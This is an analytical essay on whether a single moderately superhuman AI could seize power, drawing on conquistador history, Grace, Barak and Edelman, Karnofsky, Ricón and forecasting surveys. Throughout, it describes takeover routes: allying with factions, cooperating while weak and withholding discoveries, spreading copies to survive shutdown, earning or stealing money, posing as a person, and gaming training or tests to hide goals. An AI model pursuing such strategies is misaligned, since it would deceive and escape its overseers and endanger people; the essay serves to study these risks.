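This is a good defence of the claim that a small force can beat a much larger one, but a takeover requires more than winning battles. Afonso's ships gave him power over the places they could reach, but his success did not spread inland. Similarly, an AI with an enormous advantage in one field, such as hacking, might do great damage wherever that advantage applied and still be unable to govern a country.

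### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés better than the would-be conquerors who starved in a forest. If hundreds of small groups tried to conquer empires and three succeeded, the successes might be mostly luck.

Kokotajlo thinks this is unlikely, because the three men came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades. He also says he began with only Cortés and Pizarro, predicted there would be a similar case elsewhere, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is a weak test, because he was looking for another success, and finding one doesn't show how often such attempts failed. Powell and Thyne could give a success rate for coups because they counted the failures too.

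Someone raised this after Kokotajlo's talk. He guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said the same nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He thought the Americas had no other empires on that scale for the Spaniards to fail against.

At least one expedition against the Inca Empire failed. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado set out from Guatemala to seize its northern lands. Many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he got through, another Spaniard had already founded Quito. He was stopped by the mountains and a rival rather than by the Incas, so his failure shows how much depended on timing and route, but not that the Incas could have held out.

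The three successes are also not independent. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out and used a similar plan, so his conquest adds less evidence than it would have if he had come up with the method on his own.

### Winning by choosing a side

A few hundred Spaniards could not have conquered Mexico without Indigenous armies. Cortés is therefore a bad precedent for an AI that fights humanity using only its own abilities, but a much better one for an AI that joins an existing conflict, strengthens one side and gradually becomes a partner that nobody can remove.

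Kokotajlo drew this lesson himself. He imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders and using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

Each group that helped the Spaniards could have been right about its immediate interests, even though the result was bad for nearly everyone except the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want Tenochtitlan defeated, and they kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. Some of the empire's other subjects also lived better for a time, according to Rinke. But the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed and imposed their rule on the whole region.

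This makes the divisions within a society at least as important as the strength of the attacker. A society may also be harder to conquer if it has no single ruler who can be captured or surrender for everybody. A commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* observes that the Spaniards had much less success with the Maya, who were harder to take over because they were already divided into many small states. In Mexico, however, division helped the Spaniards by giving them allies.

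### Opponents who share news and technology

The Incas did not know that the Aztec empire had fallen eleven years earlier. Kokotajlo thinks that if they had known, they would have avoided some of their worst mistakes, such as walking unarmed into Pizarro's ambush. He contrasts them with the Japanese government of the 1850s, which learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming and kept its leader well away from the visitors. He doesn't claim that the warning alone explains why Japan kept its independence, but the contrast shows how useful a warning can be. Today, governments everywhere would hear within hours about an AI's first open attempt to seize a country.

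Technology also spreads faster between societies in regular contact. Babur, the Central Asian prince who founded the Mughal Empire, won the battle of Panipat in 1526 with a smaller force against a richer sultan, who could have afforded a far larger army. According to Subrahmanyam and Parker, Babur protected his gunmen with a line of carts tied together, a method copied from the Ottomans, and employed a gunner who was probably a former Ottoman subject. Within about ten years, firearms were common in the armies of northern India, including those of his rivals.

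An AI's opponents could copy its weapons and methods in the same way, and probably much sooner. They would find it harder to copy its intelligence, unless they had an AI of similar ability that was willing to work for them. Unlike Cortés, the AI would already know its opponents' languages, history and quarrels, and it could approach every faction remotely at the same time.

We can't tell from the cases which of these effects would be larger. They do show that an actor's initial power is a poor guide to how much it can gain, which casts doubt on the claim that a conqueror must begin stronger than everyone else. All three campaigns were regional and left rival powers standing, so they don't show that anyone can conquer the whole world. Good communications are not a complete defence, either. The Aztecs had excellent information about Cortés from the time he reached their territory, and they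 still let him into their capital.

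## Why might one AI be no more dangerous than a few very able people?

Katja Grace, one of the people Kokotajlo was answering, doubts that being somewhat cleverer than everyone else would help an AI very much. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. By superhuman AI she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her doubts apply to a moderately superhuman AI.

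### Power that comes from other people

Grace disputes the usual argument that people dominate other species because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than us would dominate us. She thinks it gets the source of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Though he is no cleverer than Alice, Bob is better off because the people who lived between them worked things out and passed them on, and because banks and phones let him cooperate with millions of strangers.

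An AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would have less power than a genius living today. To match that genius, it would also need what the genius gets from society, which is information and a role in which other people employ it, pay it or listen to it. People may refuse to give an AI such a role.

Grace then applies this to weapons. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can't buy technology that is twice as good, only a larger share of the same technology. Yet people often imagine that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would soon have weapons somewhat better than ours. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the legendary mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. If a new weapon takes that many people, an AI somewhat smarter than one person falls short of the ability needed by a factor of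 about 100,000.

The factor applies to work that many people can share, but Grace points out that for some problems, adding people doesn't help. Suppose the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to difficulty 9. Adding more mathematicians won't solve a 10, so the first AI to solve one is ahead of all humanity, even though it is only slightly better than the best person.

The factor also depends on counting the AI as a single worker, so it shrinks if the AI works faster than a person or runs as many copies. Grace accepts that a group of AI systems could achieve far more than one. She thinks AIs whose combined ability only slightly exceeded von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The usual argument doesn't establish how much thinking AI systems will do in total, or how much of it will serve their own aims.

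Grace's most important concession is that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with one another. If human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, AIs may be in a stronger position than the usual argument suggests. She calls this a guess, partly because people learn some things only by living among others and copying them.

The Manhattan Project is also a better guide to inventing a weapon than to using existing knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo failed at things that some governments already knew how to do. A single AI might succeed by applying what others had worked out, although it would still need materials and someone to handle them. Grace's argument therefore applies better to an AI that tries to out-invent the world than to one that tries to kill many people.

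She expects a moderately superhuman AI to sell its work, as most people do. A household doesn't try to develop its own private technology in competition with the rest of the economy, and she sees no reason why such an AI would. Its owners would probably keep the money, so it would not grow rich. It might still gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own aims.

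This makes an AI's power depend on the access people give it. Grace was writing in 2022, when it was easier to imagine that people would be cautious about giving access. Companies have since given AI agents passwords and permissions because the agents are much less useful without them.

### How far does cleverness get people?

Grace doubts that the cleverest people are running things, as we would expect if intelligence were the main source of power. Americans with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, has no major influence on the world.

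In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point to a similar pattern in the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who became doctors had scored higher on average than men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees, though the company heads earned three times as much. Members of parliament had scored about the same as the company heads or slightly lower. If leading a large organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, but the average head of a large Swedish company was nearer the top 20%.

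Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on Elo, the usual rating scale, while an amateur and someone moving at random may differ by anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Human ability in chess therefore varies quite widely. Programs took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion.

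But no human now has any chance against a good chess program, even one running on an ordinary laptop. Grace agrees that AI could probably beat people in many contests of this kind, but she expects smaller gains where people are already close to the limit, as in designing forks, or where the future is too chaotic to predict.

The evidence from salaries and elections is also weaker than it looks, because most clever people aren't trying to seize power, and those who want to lead usually need voters or a board to choose them. The evidence therefore shows more about how people pick leaders than about what an intelligent opponent could do without being picked. It is still a good reason not to treat intelligence as a substitute for money, allies and trust.

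### People with AI tools

Comparing an AI with an unaided person may also be the wrong test, because a rogue AI would face people with the latest AI tools, and their abilities would improve along with its own. Grace writes that an AI making pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022.

An AI agent would keep some advantages over people with AI tools. A tool with the same ability might not exist, perhaps because developers couldn't train one without also producing an agent. An agent can also choose every step with the final goal in mind, and it loses no time passing work between a person and a tool. Grace thinks the time saved matters mainly in brief tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic helps with shopping, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator.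 She suggests that agents might be substantially better at responding to fast-changing situations, while people with tools could still do most advanced science.

This is less reassuring if the attack is fast, since someone defending a computer network against an intruder may have only minutes to respond. The advantage people get from tools may also be temporary. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s a human working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone, but that today the human would presumably add nothing. And people can rely on AI tools for defence only if those tools aren't misaligned too.

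### Planning for years

Barak and Edelman expect AI to become far better than people at many short-term tasks, but not at long-term strategy. They call a task short-term if people can judge its result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. But nobody can be confident that a strategy for increasing a country's wealth over a generation will work until somebody carries it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal of the same kind.

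They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody might build a powerful AI with such goals, but argue that it would still have to beat people who had short-term AI systems of their own. They imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They expect AI engineers to be extremely useful to both companies, but an AI chief executive to have little advantage over the human one.

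Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A powerful computer can improve a weather forecast for the next few days, but further ahead it does no better than a simple average. They think business and politics are similar, because both involve many unpredictable people. An AI might see further ahead than we do, but extra intelligence would bring smaller and smaller gains.

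Training is a further obstacle. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let an AI try different actions and reward it for success. Suppose it needs to take H steps to get the reward, and that each step has a probability q of ruining the attempt. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − q)^H

If an AI has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it gets almost no successes to learn from on the longer task. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful AIs mostly on short-term objectives, which would give the AIs no particular reason to develop long-term goals.

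One commenter on a repost of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* disagreed with that last step. If an AI happened to acquire a long-term goal during training, the commenter argued, it would have a reason to do well on its short-term tasks, because good results would make the training less likely to change that goal. Its results would look the same as those of an AI that cared only about the tasks.

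AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at one hour. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

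This is good evidence that AI agents make fewer task-ending mistakes than they used to, so the training problem was less of a barrier than it seemed. It is much weaker evidence about strategy. A task can take a person two working days and still be short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because somebody can check the result at the end. They expected AI to do very well at such tasks. The longer tasks mainly show what an AI could do as part of a plan, such as breaking into a computer system, and show less about whether it would choose a better plan than its opponents.

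But a takeover might not need a brilliant plan. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the argument for safety has to cover all of them. Cortés and Pizarro relied heavily on unplanned opportunities, and an AI could do the same, with a general aim and a series of short-term successes. This makes long-range forecasting less important to the result, but it doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's argument, because people with good AI tools could use such opportunities too.

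### Corporations haven't taken over

Grace also tests the usual argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, such as earning as much money as possible, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals we want. A large corporation can do things no single person could, and many corporations seek power. If the argument shows that AI will probably take control of the future, it seems to show the same about corporations. Yet most of us think people can manage the problems corporations cause.

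Grace anticipates the reply that corporations differ from AI because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. She says anyone who thinks so should add the relevant difference to the argument as a condition and show that AI would meet it.

The most important limit on the harm a company can do seems to be its employees, who can refuse to do something terrible, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* makes a similar point about dictators, who depend on soldiers and civil servants. Employees also have their own careers to think about, so a company rarely pursues a single aim with all its strength. If copies of one AI with the same goals did all the work, the company would lose most of these restraints. But a single copy has fewer resources than even a small company, and it depends on people or other machines for nearly everything.

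Another, simpler reason why corporations don't try to take over the world may be that, as Grace points out, it would be enormously expensive and difficult, and so a bad way to pursue almost any goal. This might apply to many misaligned AIs too, but it is no reason to worry less about one that is already hostile.

A commercial organisation can become a conqueror. The British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, came to rule much of India. But this took many decades, and the company, like Cortés, needed outside help. It relied heavily on Indian soldiers and on support from the British state.

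### A hundred experts against Rome

In an old internet forum exchange, a sceptic asked readers to imagine sending 100 world-famous scientists and military strategists back in time to destroy the Roman Empire. He didn't think they could easily do it. Even if each had a machine gun, he argued, the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition.

The 100 visitors stood for an AI's starting resources, and Rome stood for our society. The visitors' modern knowledge was like whatever the AI could work out by thinking, and their machine guns were like the supercomputer it ran on. Even if the visitors knew how a machine gun works, they could not make more, because ancient Rome had no factories to make the parts. The sceptic argued that an AI similarly needs resources to get more resources, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide them.

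Another participant replied that he had chosen the wrong 100 people and the wrong plan. The participant said the group should include healers and architects to impress the Romans, charismatic preachers to start a new religion that fitted in with the existing ones, diplomats to bribe important people, and technicians to start producing better equipment. The visitors would then turn Rome's allies against it and let Rome's leaders join them, without meeting its army in open battle. The participant thought the Romans would adapt too slowly if the visitors had five to ten years.

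This is close to what happened in Mexico, where Indigenous armies did most of the fighting against the Aztecs. The sceptic wasn't convinced. He said the reply had only replaced "technological magic" with "social magic", since it assumed that an AI would be extraordinarily good at winning people over. Barak and Edelman have a similar doubt. They compare an AI trying to manipulate people to an adult trying to persuade a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy, where the adult's greater intelligence doesn't help much.

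But people, unlike dogs, can read a contract or be promised a share of the profits, and adults often hand things over to people who deceive them. In 2025, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, more than twice as much as in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Many of the forecasters it surveyed expected AI-enabled deception to increase such losses further. These losses suggest that manipulating people doesn't require magical powers, but fraud is much easier than recruiting an army, so they only modestly support the idea that an AI could win powerful allies.

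Another participant objected that an AI that joined our society and made itself useful wouldn't threaten our existence. The reply was that the AI might cooperate only while it was weak. For example, it could give us a cure for cancer while withholding discoveries that would make us strong enough to resist it later.

The comparison with Rome overstates an AI's advantage in one way and understates it in another. The visitors know about two thousand years of science that the Romans don't, while the opponents of a moderately superhuman AI would already know most of what it knows. But the visitors can't send for supplies, whereas an AI would arrive in a world already full of computers, factories and people who work for money.

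### How forecasters compared AI with other threats

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that tried to quantify such disagreements. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various global disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away. The tournament defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

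The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would. Even these rather sceptical forecasters therefore thought AI was 38 times as likely to kill everyone as a type of weapon that people might use to do so. The difference was much smaller for a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which they put at 2.1% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens.

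Experts gave higher numbers. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, according to The Economist's figures in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Bridget Williams and the institute report that experts on biological risks put the chance of extinction from all pathogens, natural and engineered, at 1.01%, compared with 0.012% for superforecasters. On these figures, AI is only about three times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. But this compares two groups who each judged their own subject, and only seven biological experts answered the final survey.

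These numbers cover everything AI might do before 2100, including what a superintelligence or a large number of systems might do, so none of them is an estimate for a single, moderately superhuman AI. They may also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

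*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, although the participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

To find out why people disagree about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading and arguing. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

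Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The most useful short-term question was about tests of whether AI systems could survive on their own, including whether they could resist attempts to shut them down. Learning the answer by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap.

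More of the gap came from what the groups expected after 2030. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived. Grace would say that those humans won because they shared what they knew, so the comparison depends on how well AIs could do the same.

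Several sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was far too high. The two groups also disagreed much less about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%.

Some of the gap in the shorter-term figures may come from how people handle ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. You could say there is a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, because you know of only one, or that 4 of the 6 sides could have a star. Both answers are reasonable, but they will sound very different to somebody deciding what to do.

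The tournament and the follow-up study are now mainly of historical interest, and AI has advanced faster than many of the participants expected. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondhand summary, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6%. That is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of AI's danger, though misjudging the speed of progress doesn't make those estimates wrong.

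Experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In its next survey, in May and June, the institute asked how the danger depends on the speed of progress. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100. The chance rises to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI if progress is that fast, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

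The faster scenario is close to what we called moderately superhuman AI, so the 10% is more relevant to our question than anything from 2022. But that estimate still allows seventy years for AI to become much more capable, and the survey didn't separate one rogue AI from many, or from people who use AI as a weapon. Forecasting Research Institute forecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

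## What could an AI do that a conspiracy of people could not?

Grace counts the AI as a single worker when comparing it with von Neumann, but an AI can add workers without recruiting anyone. This eases the tightest limit on human groups, which take a risk with every recruit. Each of the AI's other advantages removes some limits and leaves others in place.

### Growing without recruits

A conspiracy of twenty people that needs a chemist has to find one, win them over and hope they keep quiet, while an AI that needs another worker only has to find a computer to run a copy of itself. The copy has everything the model learned in training, and it is no more likely than the original to go to the police. The AI therefore doesn't have to choose between a group small enough to trust and one large enough to do more.

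Copies of an AI need hardware, which costs money and belongs to someone. Copying a model also doesn't give it new abilities. If it can't solve a problem, a thousand copies may all get stuck at the same point, while a thousand people would at least make different mistakes.

Members of a human group also want different things. They quarrel, take bribes and lose faith in the cause. Copies with the same impartial goals, in Carlsmith's sense, would have nothing to gain by betraying one another, so the police couldn't turn one into an informer by offering it a deal. This depends on the copies sharing their goals. Amodei notes that AI models behave differently in different circumstances, so a copy that writes advertisements and one that guards a bank's computers may want different things.

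Having identical copies also makes an AI easier to investigate. Investigators who get hold of one copy can run it thousands of times in different situations to learn how the others are likely to behave, which no police force can do with a captured terrorist. The AI might notice the test and behave well, but the investigators would still know far more than they usually do about a human suspect.

Human groups often fall apart when the police arrest a leader or a specialist. If people stop one copy of an AI, the rest carry on with the same knowledge. Suppose copies are running in m separate places, and the defenders have the same chance r of finding and clearing each one. The chance that at least one place survives is

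1 − r^m

If an AI has copies in 20 places and defenders have a 90% chance of removing each one, at least one copy survives about 88% of the time. Defenders need a 99% chance of removing each copy to bring that down to 18%. They have to remove every copy to stop the AI, whereas a single leak is enough to end a human conspiracy in Grimes's leak model.

This calculation overstates the AI's chances because it treats the searches as independent. The first discovery would probably show the defenders what to look for elsewhere. Even if a copy escaped the search, people would now know about it, and it may have lost its money and its human contacts.

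### Faster, broader and cheaper

An AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives, would need between one and ten weeks for planning that takes people two years, if the work were all thinking. A shorter plot also gives others less time to discover it.

Most projects involve a lot of waiting, though, which speed does little to shorten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives examples from Anthropic of things that even an AI able to improve itself could not hurry. It could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, bring forward an election date set by a constitution, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. A conspiracy that needs a general's trust would also have to take the time to earn it.

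A single model differs most from a small group in the kind of skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. One model can know a good deal about chemistry, law, accounting and computer security, and can apply published work quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

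That test takes place entirely on a computer, but much of what a laboratory scientist knows comes from practice. Aum's scientists seem to have failed at the practical work. A model that has read every relevant paper might still give instructions that an inexperienced helper couldn't follow. Its broad knowledge therefore makes up for a lack of expert advice more fully than for a lack of people with laboratory skills.

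Copies of an AI also work without wages, sleep or holidays. A copy running nonstop works 168 hours a week, more than four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. It has no career or family to protect, so it lacks one of the main restraints on a corporation's employees.

A rogue AI would have to earn or steal the money for its computers, though it would need much less than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. For tasks it can do, an AI can be much cheaper than a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that an hour of a software engineer's debugging costs $50 to $100 in wages, and that GPT-5, a 2025 model, could do the same work for $1 to $10. At those prices, the roughly $500,000 that the September 11 plot cost would buy between 50,000 and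 500,000 such tasks, but it would not buy any task that needs a pilot.

### How many copies?

Holden Karnofsky tried to estimate how large a population of AIs could become. His argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. A company that has just finished training an AI already owns, or rents, enough hardware to run a great many copies. The number it could run for a year is

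C / (r × Y)

where C is the number of operations (basic calculations) that went into training, r is the number that one copy uses each second, and Y is the number of seconds in a year, about 31.5 million.

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and use 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the same hardware could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. He puts this at something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would also outnumber all active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than 100 to 1.

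Karnofsky argues that copies of an AI could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their numbers might soon reach billions. His argument doesn't require any copy to be cleverer than a skilled person. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, and that we should worry about the AIs for the same reason.

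The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the arithmetic doesn't cover. All three hundred million AIs must want to overthrow humanity, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument, and they must be able to work together.

We can repeat the calculation with an existing model. As of September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second per copy, that much computing could run about 160,000 copies for a year. This is only an illustration, because Grok 4 can't do everything a person can do at a computer, and nobody has measured how much computing a copy would need if it could.

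The result also changes in direct proportion to the assumed running cost, as the table shows.

| Operations a second for one copy | Copies for a year, from Karnofsky's 10^30 | Copies for a year, from Grok 4's 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10^14 | 300 million | 160,000 |
| 10^15 | 30 million | 16,000 |

There is some evidence that 10^14 operations a second is too high for current models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 100 billion and 600 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. At that pace, a model would need only about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second. If Grok 4 uses about as much computation per token as GPT-5, the computing power used to train it could run between 3 million and 19 million copies.

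But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI notes that in METR's tests GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, while a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens in that time. Combining both ways of counting, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers", more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses gives a lower figure of 100,000.

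José Luis Ricón objects in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), a post on his blog Nintil, that Karnofsky's method counts calculations but ignores the memory a model takes up. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was reportedly trained on 1,024 chips. Counting only calculations, Ricón finds that those chips could run about 125,000 copies at once. But each copy takes up 350 gigabytes of memory, and each chip has at most 32 gigabytes, so the chips have room for only about 90 copies.

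One loaded model can handle many conversations at once, so this correction is much smaller than it would be if every worker needed a separate copy of the model in memory. Epoch AI's estimate already assumes that OpenAI's chips achieve only 5–30% of their theoretical output, and it roughly agrees with a separate estimate based on the number of messages people send to ChatGPT. Memory and other bottlenecks therefore seem to reduce output by a factor of 3 to 20, compared with more than 1,000 in Ricón's example.

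Companies report far fewer agents than most of these estimates. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, about a fifth of the 160,000 in the Grok 4 illustration. That figure covers one platform and leaves out everything Anthropic's customers run, so it is weak evidence of how many agents could exist. None of the areas of work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

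Any such count of copies will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. If that continued for one more year, the money that now pays for 160,000 copies would pay for about 2 million equally capable ones.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is the yardstick least like a conspiracy. He defines each citizen as a copy of a model that can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving people directions, and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies, working separately or together.

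Amodei is imprecise about the country's speed, since he also writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans. At ten times our speed, its 50 million members would do as much thinking as 500 million people, or about a tenth of the world's working-age population. Amodei and Karnofsky therefore reach similar totals, although Amodei assumes fewer, faster and cleverer workers.

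Unlike a terrorist cell, which has to hide because it can't survive discovery, a country can usually operate openly. It can negotiate, trade, make threats and lose a few thousand members without collapsing. Amodei expects the AIs in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to divide their efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, building relationships and statecraft. A conspiracy of people could attempt one or two of these at most.

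It is less clear whether the fifty million geniuses would act as one country. Amodei rejects the idea that a powerful AI must pursue a single goal with all its strength. His company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Geniuses with conflicting aims might disagree as much as the people of any other country. But Amodei also expects some harmful behaviour to be focused and persistent, partly because AI has to become more consistent to finish longer tasks.

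### What is left without the science fiction?

Many stories about AI takeover rely on microscopic machines that build anything, an AI that makes itself vastly more intelligent, or an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Ricón suspects that readers who find these ideas absurd also dismiss the whole danger, so he leaves all three out of his essay. He also assumes that no great scientific discoveries remain that would transform an AI's power, and that the AI can manipulate people no better than the best human con artist.

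Ricón's AI keeps the advantages of speed, memory and planning. It can do any mental task that some living person can do, but about 100 times faster, and it remembers everything it has read. He also gives it a hostile goal and assumes that every attempt to make it safe has failed, because he wants to know what it could do rather than how likely it is to turn against us.

Ricón asks what stops a company such as Google from being perfectly efficient. Each employee can do only a few kinds of work and can't read a colleague's mind, so the company needs meetings and layers of managers. People also resign, play office politics or leak to journalists. He then imagines that everyone at Google could share thoughts instantly, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster. He believes this company could threaten humanity's survival, given enough time.

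Ricón thinks Karnofsky puts too much weight on the size of the AI population. In his view, one well-organised system with these abilities is dangerous however many agents it contains. His example of Google running at 100 times normal speed doesn't quite support that, because it still involves a workforce far larger than any terrorist group. Google has more than 100,000 employees, and at that speed they would do as much thinking as 10 million people.

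Ricón is more cautious about what intelligence can achieve in politics. He points out that Hitler was an exceptional speaker but depended on a national resentment that already existed, and that many accidents could have stopped him. No speaker could have persuaded Germans of that time to devote themselves to making paperclips. Ricón also doubts that an AI could find a reliable way to start a civil war, because societies are too hard to predict.

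He makes a similar argument about manipulation. Advertisers and salespeople have had strong financial reasons to discover powerful psychological tricks, but have found none that works on everyone. An AI probably wouldn't find one either, but it could use the ordinary tricks on thousands of people at once, while a human con artist can manage only a few victims.

The remaining routes to power are familiar from human crime and business. An AI could earn or steal money online, pose as a person, and employ people who don't know whom they are working for. These precedents make Ricón's case more believable than one that depends on abilities no one has seen. They also help defenders, since banks and police already look for fraud.

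Much depends on whether the AI has enough time. Planning would improve its chances at every step, but a plan with many steps also gives people many chances to notice it. Ricón considers Karnofsky's scenario less likely than Karnofsky does, and thinks the outcome depends on the AI's surroundings. In his view, the same AI would be nearly helpless in seventeenth-century London, and a modern society could make itself harder to attack by improving its computer security and its defences against disease.

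### Data centres and shutdown

A human conspirator can hide in a spare room, but a large model can't run usefully on most of the devices that are easiest to hack. Even GPT-3 needs far more memory than a typical home computer has, and splitting a model among thousands of such computers makes it very slow, because each part has to wait for data from the others. Ricón concludes that a rogue AI could make good use of its copies only in large data centres. A handful of companies own most of these, so good security at those companies would protect most of the hardware a rogue AI could use effectively.

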